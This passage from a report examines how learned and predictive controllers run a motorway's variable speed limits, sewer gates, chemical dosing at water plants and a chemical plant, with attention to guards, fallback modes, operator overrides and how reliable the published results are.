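From 8 March to 8 September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. Zhang and colleagues reported the average daily share that reached the signs unchanged and the share that each guard altered.

| Gantries and period | Unchanged | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All, westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
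| All, eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All, eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum only, westbound, whole day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 70 mph maximum only, westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum only, eastbound, whole day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 70 mph maximum only, eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

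According to the paper's abstract, the policy is in control "up to 98% of the time", but that figure holds only for gantries with the full 70 mph maximum. Across all gantries, the guards altered roughly one decision in six.

There is a fair argument for leaving out the gantries with lower maximum speed limits. In light traffic the policy selects 70 mph at every gantry, and the guard cuts this to 55 or 65 mph at these ones. The corrections repeat all night because every gantry uses the same policy, so they are little evidence of how well the policy responds to traffic.

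The whole-day figures make the policy look better than it is, because they include times when the road is clear, 70 mph is the obvious choice and the guards have nothing to correct. In the eastbound peak, when congestion tests the guards, they changed 13.5% of decisions even without the low-maximum gantries, nearly all through speed matching. That figure is more useful to an operator deciding whether such a system could run without its guards.

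None of these percentages includes masking. Zhang and colleagues counted the policy's output after the mask had removed the forbidden options, so a decision forced by the mask could still count as unchanged. There is no public figure for how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

Gigax's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that the count had reached 70 million decisions a year after the launch, and repeats the 98% figure. No one seems to have published a later breakdown by guard.

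### Learned policy against the earlier rules

Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with the rule-based algorithm on a four-mile section where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. For the westbound morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024, they calculated what drivers would have encountered. If a driver's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 mph.

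The learned policy gave that warning in 88.6% of cases and the rule-based algorithm in 74.4%. False warnings, where a driver passed a 30 mph sign and never slowed below 40, were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7% respectively. Both algorithms used the same radar data from the same mornings, so differences in weather or demand can't explain the result. Drivers responded only to the learned policy's signs, so the comparison may slightly favour one algorithm.

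The choice of sensor mattered almost as much as the choice of algorithm. The learned policy appeared to give 98.0% of the warnings it should have when judged by the same radar data it used as input. Cameras revealed slow traffic that the radar averages had hidden. Using the cameras' speeds as input raised the policy's success rate from 88.6% to 94.0% without retraining. Anyone checking a learned controller should use sensors that the controller doesn't depend on.

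The policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. The team identified 546 such events by hand in data from January to June 2024, some of it from the open-loop period. On average, the policy lowered a limit less than a minute after congestion began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm, a reported reduction of 75%. The traffic centre's records lagged by more than nine minutes.

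Some staff at the centre now check the nearby cameras for a crash when a limit drops at an odd time or place. This is a sensible use of the system, but switching off the controller would also take away one of their ways of finding crashes.

### Crashes before and after

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues also report a 26% reduction in the crash rate and a 50% reduction in secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash. They call the results preliminary. Both figures compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, but rule-based control ran the signs for more than eight months of that second year, so neither figure isolates the effect of the learned policy.

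The 26% figure appears to be two percentages added together. Crashes while the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one had they existed, fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The total hardly changed, going from 42.0 to 42.3 crashes a month.

The signs may still have had an effect, because traffic on I-24 grew by 6.6% and crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two neighbouring motorways, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation. The department reports the 14% figure, not the 26%. So does the most recent official account, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026).

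The state's report also divides the crashes by phase, each compared with the same months in earlier years:

| Phase | Control of the signs | Change in primary crashes |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Before the AI-DSS | −18% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | AI-DSS with fixed rules | −1% |
| March to December 2024 | AI-DSS with the learned policy | −16% |

The largest fall came before the AI-DSS controlled anything, so the phases vary for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. The difference between the last two rows is therefore weak evidence that the learned policy had an effect. In the last phase, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but these changes are too small to interpret.

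Gu and Han (2025) give a better estimate for the signs as a whole in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a state-sponsored University of Tennessee study. They used other Nashville motorways to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the speed and lane signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, the type that queue warnings should prevent, which is 14% fewer than the predicted 1,314. Their reported 18.1% fall in serious injuries is less reliable, because the table behind it shows a rise, with 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.

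Their count of secondary crashes gives little support to the 50% figure. There were 97 in the year before the signs, 78 in the first year after and 96 in the second, which was the first full year after the learned policy took over. Secondary crashes fell 18% from the two years before the signs to the two years after.

Gu and Han also found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They attribute this largely to cautious speed limits, although traffic also grew. Many drivers ignore the signs, particularly in the fast lane on the way into Nashville, which weakens both good and bad warnings.

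The economic estimates differ just as widely. The state calculated benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han calculated $1.13. They assumed different lifespans and discount rates, but much of the gap comes from how they treated deaths. The state counted one prevented fatal crash a year, worth $13.2 million, and Gu and Han left deaths out because the numbers were too small.

A cleaner test would have switched the controller off on selected days, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling plants. The Tennessee Department of Transportation decided against switching the signs off because it did not want to deprive drivers of the possible benefits. But alternating the learned policy with the rule-based algorithm would have kept the signs working, measured what the policy adds, and given the traffic centre regular practice in handing control back.

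## Sewer networks under predictive control

Sewer utilities were using planning software to control gates and pumps decades before a learned policy set speed limits on I-24. The US Environmental Protection Agency's design guide *Real Time Control of Urban Drainage Networks* (2006) dates one such system, in Seattle, to the mid-1980s. Québec City followed in 1999 and South Bend, Indiana, in 2012. Most of this software uses model predictive control (MPC) instead of a trained policy.

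Many older cities have combined sewers, in which rainwater and sewage share a pipe. In dry weather, all the flow reaches the treatment plant. In a heavy storm, the pipe fills, and diversion structures spill the untreated excess into a river or creek to keep it from backing up into streets and basements. Cities can reduce these overflows by building storage tanks, which are expensive, or by making better use of the pipes they have. Rain falls unevenly and runoff takes time to travel, so one large sewer may be half empty while another overflows. A controller can hold water in the emptier sewer and release it once the plant has room.

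Switching off the controller is not automatically safe, as at a drinking-water plant, because a closed gate can flood the houses upstream and an open one can overload the pipes downstream.

### One control cycle

Louisville, Kentucky, has used MPC since 2006, with the same Csoft software as Québec City. Tao, Pleau, Akridge and colleagues, in *Analytics and Optimization Reduce Sewage Overflows to Protect Community Waterways in Kentucky*, a paper by the sewer district and its supplier Tetra Tech, describe the cycle:

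1. Every five minutes, the SCADA system collects rainfall, water levels, flows, gate positions, pump rates and alarms, and the software receives a new rain forecast based on radar.
2. A hydraulic model converts the rain into the flows that should reach the controlled part of the network over the next six hours.
3. An optimiser searches for the gate and pump settings with the lowest total penalty over those six hours, within the capacity of the pipes, pumps and storage.
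4. SCADA sends the resulting flow setpoints to the PLCs at each site, which move the equipment.

The plan covers 72 five-minute steps, of which only the first takes effect.

The penalty is a sum of volumes, each multiplied by a price per unit of volume. In symbols:

cost = Σ *a*t × *w*i × *V*i,t

Here *V*i,t is the volume of type *i* (such as floodwater, or overflow at a particular outfall) at step *t*, and *w*i is its weight. The factor *a*t shrinks for later steps because forecasts become less reliable. Louisville gives flooding the highest weight, followed by overflows, incomplete treatment, slow emptying of the sewers, and finally gate movements and pump starts, which wear out the equipment.

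Suppose a storm brings 10,000 cubic metres more than the treatment plant can take, and a tunnel has room for 6,000. The optimiser's penalties per cubic metre are 100 for flooding, 10 for overflow into a small creek and 3 for overflow into a large river. Filling the tunnel and spilling the other 4,000 into the river gives a total penalty of 12,000, while spilling them into the creek gives 40,000. Holding back another 500 would cut the river overflow to 3,500 but flood the streets with the 500, for a total penalty of 500 × 100 + 3,500 × 3 = 60,500. The optimiser selects the river because that option has the lowest penalty. If moving a gate adds a penalty of 60, the optimiser will move one only if that keeps more than 20 cubic metres out of the river.

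The optimiser penalises flooding heavily but does not forbid it, presumably because no plan could prevent flooding in an extreme storm, so a ban would leave the problem with no solution.

Louisville's optimisation problem has more than 100,000 constraints and 33,000 yes-or-no variables, for choices such as whether a pump is on. In tests with a 20-minute limit, solving for all the variables at once ran out of time in seven of eight cases. Tetra Tech's shortcut fixes many of the variables at their values from the previous plan and revises them in batches. It took at most 3.1 seconds and produced plans of nearly the same quality. In live use the optimiser has 90 seconds, and it has a workable plan from the outset because it starts from the previous one.

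### Québec City

To reopen Jacques-Cartier Beach on the St Lawrence for water sports, the Québec Urban Community, then the regional authority, had to limit sewer overflows to two per summer. *Global predictive real-time control of Quebec Urban Community's westerly sewer network* (Pleau, Pelletier and colleagues, 2001) describes the controller for this task, which was running by mid-August 1999. In each control period, the controller takes in new measurements and forecasts, treats the forecast as certain, and finds the flow setpoints that minimize its objective function within the network's physical and operating limits. Overflow volumes were lower than with fixed settings, which the team attributes to storing water in two existing tunnels and using the treatment plant's full capacity.

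The case for controlling the whole network from one place came from simulation. Villeneuve, Jolicoeur and colleagues (2000), in *The Choice of a Real-Time Control Strategy for Combined Sewer Overflow Control*, compared three control strategies with conventional operation over 32 real rainfalls. Network-wide predictive control did best on overflows and flood protection, and cut the cost of the city's long-term overflow plan by 22%. Martin Pleau, a developer of the software, co-wrote both papers.

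In Louisville, the same software controlled five sites and kept a measured 620 million gallons (2.3 million cubic metres) out of local waterways in its first nine months, within the range that the feasibility study had predicted. The district's larger figure, more than two billion gallons a year, comes from a simulation of a year with typical rain.

Québec City later extended real-time control from sewers to the Lorette River. After floods in 2005 and 2013, the city built two basins of 100,000 cubic metres each and a forecasting system to manage them, as Tao, Pleau and colleagues (2018) report in *Urban Flood Mitigation in Quebec City*. Mistakes are more serious there, because a badly timed release could flood homes.

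### South Bend

South Bend, a city of about 100,000 people, used to spill one to two billion gallons a year from its sewers, according to EPA's *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2021). It also had 25 to 30 overflows a year in dry weather. The city installed more than 120 sensors in 2008. It added nine motorised valves in 2010, according to the City of South Bend, and began network-wide control in 2012.

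Québec City computes its setpoints centrally, whereas in South Bend, software agents across the network trade pipe capacity with one another to determine how far each valve opens. Landers (2021) describes a hydraulic model that simulates the effects of coming rain and a machine-learning component that improves these predictions. An optimisation algorithm, not the learned component, operates the valves.

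The published reductions use different starting points:

| Reduction in overflow volume | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 70%, or one billion gallons a year | 2008 to 2014 | EPA |
| More than 70% | After the 2012 agreement with the federal government | The control system's developer, quoted by Landers |
| 80% | Since 2012 | Xylem, which bought the developer in 2018 |

The last figure comes from Xylem's *South Bend, Indiana reduces combined sewer overflow 80 percent, saves 400 million*, which reports 165 monitoring sites and 13 automated gates and valves.

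None of these figures isolates the effect of automatic control. The dry-weather overflows stopped within a year of the city installing sensors, before it had any automated valves, and Landers reports that the flow data helped by improving maintenance. From 2012 to 2021 the city also spent a total of about $150 million on treatment plant upgrades, sewer separation and the control system.

Much of the financial saving also came from the sensors. In 2021 the city replaced $713 million of remaining construction with a $276 million plan. Its director of public works told Landers that the old plan relied on inaccurate data and would have made some structures too large and others too small. The city would keep this benefit even if operators switched off the automatic valves.

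Control can't add capacity to a sewer network. ABC57's *"Smart sewers" averted a pollution crisis for South Bend*, a local television report, describes record rain that backed up the sewers and flooded streets. The founder of the system's developer said it had at least sent the first and dirtiest flow to the treatment plant.

### Stepping down one level at a time

EPA's 2006 guide has a simple rule for failures: if the system can no longer support its present mode, it should drop automatically to the next mode that it can fully support. The guide also lists the parts that each mode needs. Together, the rule and the list give this order:

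| Mode | What it needs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Network-wide optimisation | Rain forecast, live network model and everything below | The forecast or model fails |
| Network-wide rules | Central control server and everything below | The control server fails |
| Regional rules | SCADA server, communications and everything below | SCADA or communications fail |
| Local automatic control | PLC and local instruments | The PLC fails or loses power |
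| Local manual control | Instruments and a person at the site | |

An operator in the control room can also command sites remotely, as long as the communications and PLCs work.

The bottom row is weaker than it looks because most stations have no staff on site. Until someone arrives, a gate stays in its current position or a cautious default one. A storm that knocks out power may leave gates at many stations stuck this way at once.

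In Louisville, the optimisation can continue when one site has a fault. If a gate's motor fails, the software changes that gate from "optimal" to "static", calculates the flow through it from its measured opening, and plans the other gates around it. Each site also has local rules that take over if a sensor or actuator fails or communication is lost. Emergency weirs, which are fixed walls that water spills over when it rises too high, need neither power nor software. Some of these safeguards cost extra because the district had to replace older PLCs that lacked the computing power to run several modes.

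Québec City may have configured its stations differently. EPA reports that operations staff in South Bend can take over any valve or gate at any time, but it describes no automatic order of fallback. It is unclear from this account what a valve does when its agent loses contact with the others.

Both EPA guides recommend keeping the lower levels of control in working order. The 2006 guide advises utilities to develop and test them even if they intend to run on optimisation. The 2021 guide adds that a new system should perform at least as well as the one it replaces, and that operators should help design it from the start and be able to override any remote site manually.

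Louisville's operators feared that a malfunction would send sewage into streets and homes. The district therefore started each new site with a wide safety margin. For example, it first kept stored water well below the design limit, then raised the level as the operators gained confidence.

### What the operator can read

To find out why a gate is closed, an operator can look up the forecast, the predicted water levels and the prices in the objective. If the controller is saving space for rain that has already passed to the north, the operator has a specific reason to override it. A neural policy normally produces only the gate setting, so the operator has no predicted level to compare with the sensor reading. According to the 2006 guide, operators can also use a live model to test alternatives before acting.

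Louisville's operators can change the controller's goal as well as its actions. They can choose a management strategy themselves, such as steady treatment or flood protection, or let rainfall and water levels trigger the choice. A learned policy would need retraining for a new goal unless its designers had trained it on several. Similarly, when a gate breaks, MPC software edits the model, but a policy trained only with working gates would be operating in conditions its training didn't cover.

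However, MPC is harder to understand than rule-based control, which EPA calls transparent. EPA says that operators can't readily follow the optimisation algorithm. They can't trace 100,000 constraints by hand during a storm. EPA's guide recommends optimisation only where it clearly outperforms rules by enough to justify the extra cost and maintenance.

### Wrong forecasts, failed sensors and outdated models

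In 2006, the EPA considered forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead unreliable for storms of more than an inch of rain, the storms that matter most. Louisville's system plans only six hours ahead, but it can't use a much shorter horizon because its most distant sites need that long for good planning. It reduces the effect of forecast errors by replanning often and penalizing stored water levels within two feet of the maximum.

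Louisville checks its sensors in pairs. If two sensors measuring the same thing differ by more than a threshold, the software rejects both, because the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Two sensors with the same error would pass this check. EPA's 2006 guide also describes a major gate whose position indicator was wired backwards and showed "open" when the gate was closed. Nobody noticed for years, and an optimiser relying on that indicator would have used the wrong gate position in every storm.

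The network model can also be wrong from the start or go out of date as pipes clog and crews rebuild stations. Louisville's software adjusts its model every five minutes to match measured flows, which helps most where there are meters. Wilmington, Delaware, which also uses Csoft, took longer than planned to reach its expected performance. According to EPA, sediment or roots had blocked up to half of some pipes, and the control logic at a pumping station differed from what the city had on record. A policy trained in a simulation of the same network would have contained both errors. With MPC, staff can at least compare predicted and measured levels to see where to send a crew.

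## Chemical dosing at the Drayton Valley water plant

An RL agent sets a chemical dose at the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, Canada. Unlike the sewer controllers in Louisville and Québec City, it does not plan with a hydraulic model that engineers can check against the real pipes. Its developers say it also keeps learning while it controls the plant, whereas the I-24 policy does not change between releases.

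The chemical is a coagulant, which makes fine particles in river water clump together before the water reaches the plant's ultrafiltration membranes. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* explains that the wrong dose can clog the membranes. The plant then has to replace them early or backwash them more often by pushing treated water through in reverse. After the coagulant is added, the water still passes through the membranes and gets a final dose of chlorine before it reaches the town's taps, so coagulant is safer for a learning controller to dose than chlorine would be.

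### A pilot plant that drained to the sewer

The project began in 2020 with a miniature treatment plant inside the working one. The university's partners were the town, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and ISL Adapt, an offshoot of the engineering firm that built the main plant. In the miniature plant, the team could clog the filters on purpose and record how the sensors responded. Adam White, one of the researchers, said in Davidson's *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community* (2021) that safety and regulatory concerns ruled out such experiments on a real plant. All the water the miniature plant treated went to the sewer, according to Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021).

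In *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2022) describes how an agent controlled the pilot by sending new setpoints to its PLC, while ordinary PID loops adjusted the equipment to match. Engineers could watch a live dashboard and decide whether to step in. Liu argues that treatment plants suit RL partly because their built-in safety layers block dangerous actions, so an inexperienced agent can try things out safely. That assumption was reasonable for the pilot because nobody drank its water, but it is much harder to justify for a plant that supplies a town.

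In one of Liu's experiments, the agent learned to cut the coagulant dose to zero. This was the best setting in winter, when the river is clear, but it would be wrong in spring, when meltwater turns the river brown.

The pilot also responded slowly. After the dose rose from zero to the maximum of 10 millilitres a minute, the organic carbon reading in the filtered water took about 30 minutes to start changing and about three hours to settle. An operator who corrects a bad dose may have to wait just as long to find out whether the correction worked.

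Liu's account of the dosing pump contains a useful warning for anyone who lets software write setpoints. The pilot calculated the pump's rate from the setpoint and a second stored number, the scale value:

dose = 10 × setpoint ÷ scale value (millilitres a minute)

If the setpoint exceeded the scale value, the pump ran at its full 10 millilitres a minute. With a scale value of 50, a setpoint of 20 gave a dose of 4 millilitres a minute. If someone entered a scale value of 10 by mistake, the same setpoint would give the maximum dose. The pump would stay within its capacity, but it would overdose the water when the command could have been rejected. A safety guard should therefore check the actual dose as well as the number the agent sends.

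### The case for learning in service

*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the developers' reason for letting a controller keep learning. Its co-authors include Adam White and Martha White, who later co-founded RLCore, the company that sells the Drayton Valley agent.

Janjua and colleagues argue that a treatment plant depends on many things its sensors can't measure. Snowmelt, farm runoff and storms change the river, and a fire in town can suddenly raise demand. The sensors also get dirty, then read differently after cleaning. An agent may correctly learn how much a higher dose reduces turbidity (cloudiness) but predict badly when a storm makes the river cloudier. Since no practical set of sensors could cover all these causes, the researchers want the agent to keep correcting itself from recent data.

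They tested this idea on prediction, not control. The paper does not name the town, but the data probably came from Liu's pilot rather than the main plant. The plant in the paper reports 480 values every second, close to the 473 Liu counted, and it runs a membrane test at 4:30 every morning, as Liu's pilot did.

A neural network received the 185 sensor values that varied, a running average of each, and the plant's operating mode. For a chosen sensor, it predicted a weighted sum of future readings:

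*G*t = *o*t+1 + γ*o*t+2 + γ²*o*t+3 + …

Here *o* is the sensor reading and γ is 0.99, so roughly the next 100 readings matter most. After each reading, the network compares its previous prediction with the new reading plus γ times its new prediction, then adjusts itself slightly to shrink the difference. Suppose a pressure holds steady at 50 units. The correct sum is 50 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 5,000. If the next reading is 60 and the network still predicts 5,000, the difference is 60 + 0.99 × 5,000 − 5,000 = 10, so the prediction moves up a little. The network can learn this way at every step, without waiting 100 steps to check each prediction.

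The team replayed recorded data in order, as if the predictor were running live. In the first test, the network trained on four days in November 2022 and predicted the fifth. A frozen version did well, as the team expected, because conditions seldom change much in a day.

In the second test, the team trained the network on data from 1 to 23 November and used the following week to choose its settings. The network then ran on data from 1 to 7 December, predicting about 17 minutes ahead. Both the frozen and the adapting versions started far from the correct values, but only the adapting version closed the gap and stayed close for the rest of the week. The paper shows this for two sensors, which measure the incoming water temperature and the pressure on the membrane.

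This is fairly good evidence that a frozen predictor can go out of date within weeks at such a plant. It is weaker evidence for learning at every step, because Janjua and colleagues did not test a predictor that engineers retrain every night or every week and check before release. They accept that daily updates are enough for some cooling systems, but argue that water readings change enough within a day to be worth learning from immediately. They also measured only prediction errors in a replay, where errors do no harm, whereas a wrong dose in a working plant changes the water and therefore the data the controller learns from next.

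The paper called the usual RL methods for direct control "notoriously brittle and difficult to tune". It instead proposed ordinary if-then rules triggered by the learned predictions, because operators could understand such rules. RLCore's later product description mentions only "constrained reinforcement learning", so it is unclear how much of that plan RLCore kept.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026), a study based on a wastewater plant in northern China, calls learning by trial on a working plant unacceptable because it could cause illegal discharges. The study instead used 227 records, about one a day, to build a virtual plant and trained its policies there for 50,000 steps. The two best policies scored about 70 on the study's reward, compared with 61 for the proportional dosing rule already in practical use, but this test took place in the same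 virtual plant. Both policies also settled on low doses, where an error in a model built from so few records could do the most harm. Training offline protects the real plant during training, but the policy still needs testing there afterwards.

### From the pilot to the town's supply

In March 2024 the Drayton Valley system was still a pilot. *AI makes a splash in water treatment optimization* (2024), published by Alberta Innovates, the project's public funder, describes a learning algorithm that adjusted coagulant, pumping and cleaning in the miniature plant, and mentions hopes of eventually using it in the main plant. RLCore's founders set up the company in October 2024.

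RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* compares the agent with operators' dosing at the town's plant in 2025, so the move happened between those dates. No public account seems to give the day the agent first took control or the tests it had to pass. Alberta Municipalities, the association of the province's towns and cities, still calls the project a pilot in *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*, even though it describes automatic dosing throughout the day.

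RLCore launched the commercial version, RLTune, in June 2026. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that the company's technology is in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. Amii is not an independent source, because both Whites are Amii fellows.

### Limits, alarms and an off button

RLCore's public descriptions of its product give this sequence:

1. The agent starts with a "warm-up" on historical data, usually from one or two years of operation.
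2. Operators specify which readings the agent receives, which setpoints it may change, what counts as a good result and which limits apply.
3. The agent runs on a computer at the plant and writes setpoints to the existing control system, which operates the equipment.
4. The agent uses the plant's response to keep updating its policy.

The first step comes from WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, which is based on interviews with RLCore's founders. The next two steps come mainly from RLCore's *Deployment & Integration*. Both sources describe the continuous learning in the last step.

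RLCore's *Safety Guardrails* lists a permitted range for each setpoint and a limit on how far it may move in one step. Operators can also set limits on process measurements, and they receive alarms. The setpoint limits are simple arithmetic, so they hold whatever the agent has learned. A policy that keeps learning may change after engineers test it, but its setpoint limits stay the same until a person changes them.

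The limit on each dose change has to account for how slowly the water responds. Suppose operators allow doses between 20 and 40 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and a change of up to 1 mg/L every five minutes. If the first effect takes 30 minutes to appear, as in the pilot, the agent can add 6 mg/L in six steps before any reading reflects the first step. Keeping that increase to 2 mg/L would require a limit of about 0.33 mg/L per step. The agent would then need five hours to go from the lowest dose to the highest, which may be too slow when a storm muddies the river. RLCore has not published the limits it uses in Drayton Valley.

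Its description also does not specify whether the limits run in the PLC, where they would keep working after a fault in the agent's computer, or in the same software as the agent.

The last item on RLCore's list is an "on-off button (cascade mode)". In process control, a loop in cascade mode takes its setpoint from a higher-level controller. Taking the loop out of cascade normally leaves it running on a local setpoint that a person can change. In Drayton Valley, operators then go back to adjusting the coagulant dose by hand. If the loop keeps the agent's last setpoint, pressing the button doesn't correct a bad dose, so an operator has to choose a new setpoint and keep adjusting it as the river changes.

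This kind of override requires an operator who is available and knows what dose to choose. In 2021, White hoped the system would help remote communities, where a skilled operator might not be present to notice a clogged filter or contaminated water. An off button would protect these communities least, even though they may benefit most from automatic dosing.

### When an operator takes over

RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, told WaterWorld that operators should step in when, for example, they expect a big football game to increase the load on the plant, because the agent has no information about the game.

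Martha White, the company's chief technology officer, said the agent does not learn directly from what operators do when they take manual control. It learns from them only indirectly, because the historical data used in the warm-up include the results of their past decisions.

An operator who raises the dose ahead of a storm therefore doesn't teach the agent to do the same next time. If the operator switches the agent back on too early, it may reduce the dose again for the same reasons as before. The advantage is that one operator's mistake or unusual caution doesn't become part of the policy. White's statement leaves open whether the agent still learns from sensor readings during manual control. If it does, interruptions could affect its learning, a problem with its own theoretical literature.

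Nobody appears to have published how often operators in Drayton Valley have taken over from the agent, or what share of its actions the limits changed. Zhang and colleagues did report that share for I-24. A count of takeovers would also need to include the reasons for them, because a low number could mean that the agent dosed well or that nobody was watching closely.

### What the reported savings rest on

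RLCore reports that the Drayton Valley plant saved 13% on coagulant, but describes this in one place as lower chemical use and in another as lower chemical costs, which could differ if prices changed. Alberta Municipalities also reports a 13% cut in chemical use, and says the plant wasted 15% less water in backwashing.

Neither of them explains how the comparison worked. The plant needs less coagulant in a year when the river is cleaner, whoever sets the dose, so a fair test would run the agent and the operators on parallel filters or on alternating days. RLCore also says that water quality stayed high but gives no measurements, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent dosed more precisely or just closer to the minimum.

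The company also reports that average response time fell from 12 hours to one hour and calls this a 95% improvement, though the reduction is about 92%. A faster response is plausible, since operators rarely change a chemical dose more than once a day. White told WaterWorld that people have no time to sit at a terminal and adjust a dose every five minutes.

A second agent adjusts the flow and duration of the backwash. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that membrane permeability, or how easily water passes through, rose 25% over ten months. The agent's membranes started less permeable than a comparison set and ended more permeable. This is a better test than a comparison between years because both sets treated the same river water. But an agent from ISL ran the comparison set until September, so for most of the year the test compared two agents rather than an agent with ordinary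 control. RLCore values an extra year of membrane life at $300,000 but says only that the result may extend membrane life.

At EPCOR, a utility owned by the city of Edmonton, an RLCore agent controls a different process. It runs scrubbers, which use chemicals to remove foul-smelling hydrogen sulphide from the air at a wastewater plant. RLCore reports on its home page that the scrubbers used 47% less chemical within a year. RLCore's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a saving of only about 25% at a wastewater plant that its summary does not name. Together with the $75,000 in the title, this implies an earlier chemical bill of around $300,000 a year. The two percentages may describe different sites or periods.

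In its June 2026 press release, RLCore reports savings of 15–25% on chemicals and energy in live use. The 13% in Drayton Valley and the 47% at EPCOR are both outside that range. The release also quotes managers at both organisations. Shelley Terry, in charge of Drayton Valley's infrastructure, says that chemical use is down and that there are "fewer surprises in the control room". Her comments confirm that the town is satisfied but include no measurements. All the published savings come from RLCore or from organisations that support it.

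### Advice, daily retraining and a long human review

Other plants have used learned models with less freedom, or have published more about how they handed over control.

| System | Who or what applies a new setting | Change during service | Published record of people taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley | The agent, within limits | Continuous learning, according to RLCore | None found |
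| ODIN, four US wastewater plants | Plant staff | Models recalibrated to plant data | Not applicable, because staff make every change |
| Cooling of two building sites, by Luo and colleagues | The controller, within limits | Daily retraining | Planned switches to ordinary control on alternate days |
| ENEOS, Yokkaichi | The controller, within limits | Not stated | No manual takeover in 35 days in early 2022 |

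*Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, by Johnson, Yang and colleagues, describes ODIN, which combines machine learning with a conventional model of the treatment process. ODIN recommends settings such as chemical doses and oxygen levels, but doesn't directly control any of the four plants. At the Durham plant in Oregon, staff decide whether to accept each recommendation and enter the accepted ones into SCADA at fixed times of day. This fits official advice to keep a person in the loop. Johnson and colleagues say they keep ODIN disconnected from the controls for cybersecurity, and that the manual step also helps staff build trust in it.

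An error at the Agua Nueva plant in Arizona shows the benefit. Two treatment tanks there share a pump that removes surplus sludge, so ODIN assigned half of the pump's flow to the tank it was modelling. When the other tank went out of service in autumn 2023, all the flow came from the modelled tank, but ODIN still counted only half. Its estimate of the sludge in that tank drifted away from the measurements and matched them fairly well again only after the other tank returned to service. ODIN uses the same model to advise on how much sludge to remove. A controller with direct authority could have acted on the wrong estimate for weeks.

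ODIN's developers have also designed a test for when to stop trusting its estimates. Staff get a warning if the gap between an estimate and the laboratory measurement goes outside a 95% confidence band. If the gap goes outside a 99% band, an alarm marks the estimate as unfit for use. In a rerun of data from Durham, this test would have raised alarms in October and November 2023. A similar alarm could switch control from a dosing agent to its fallback controller.

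When a controller only gives advice, people can apply just a few changes a day. ODIN makes recommendations one to three times a day. Changing a dose every five minutes would take 288 manual entries a day, so the precise control RLCore is selling depends on letting the agent change the dose itself.

Google's cooling systems acted directly. The data-centre controller that Gamble and Gao described could switch automatically to a backup, but RLCore's published list of guardrails does not include an automatic fallback.

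Janjua and colleagues also point out that Luo's team deliberately avoided training on operators' historical data in the later building trials, because operators try too narrow a range of actions. RLCore's agent, by contrast, starts from a record of cautious dosing. That record contains little information about doses nobody used, so the agent has to learn about them on the working plant, within the operators' limits.

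ENEOS, a Japanese materials company, first trained its controller on a simulator built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the system's supplier, Yokogawa, describes the controller's use on a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves there about every 15 minutes. After the simulator training, engineers checked the controller's actions and trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted.

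The policy controlled the valves directly only after that. Fixed rules limited its actions, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover, and all products met their specifications. Over the following year, ENEOS measured about 40% lower steam use than under manual control. The company says the policy has now run for more than four years without any problems caused by the model, but it has published no count of takeovers after the first 35 days.

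ENEOS's step-by-step review is a good model for a water plant because operators saw how the policy behaved in the real process before it could act alone. However, PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the policy resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining, which suggests that it does not learn during operation. If so, its four years of operation support careful testing of a fixed policy, but not the continuous learning used in Drayton Valley.

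## Voltage and topology control on power grids

In the Drayton Valley pilot, a wrong dose took about half an hour to show up in the filtered water. Faults on a power grid can spread within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, so much of the research on overriding learned grid controllers is about automatic methods.

Researchers have built learned controllers for voltage control and topology control. Voltage control keeps the voltage within limits at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect to the grid. Operators do this by changing generators' voltage setpoints, switching capacitors and reactors on or off, and moving transformer taps. Topology control changes which lines and substation connections are in use to redirect power away from overloaded lines.

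### The voltage controller in Jiangsu

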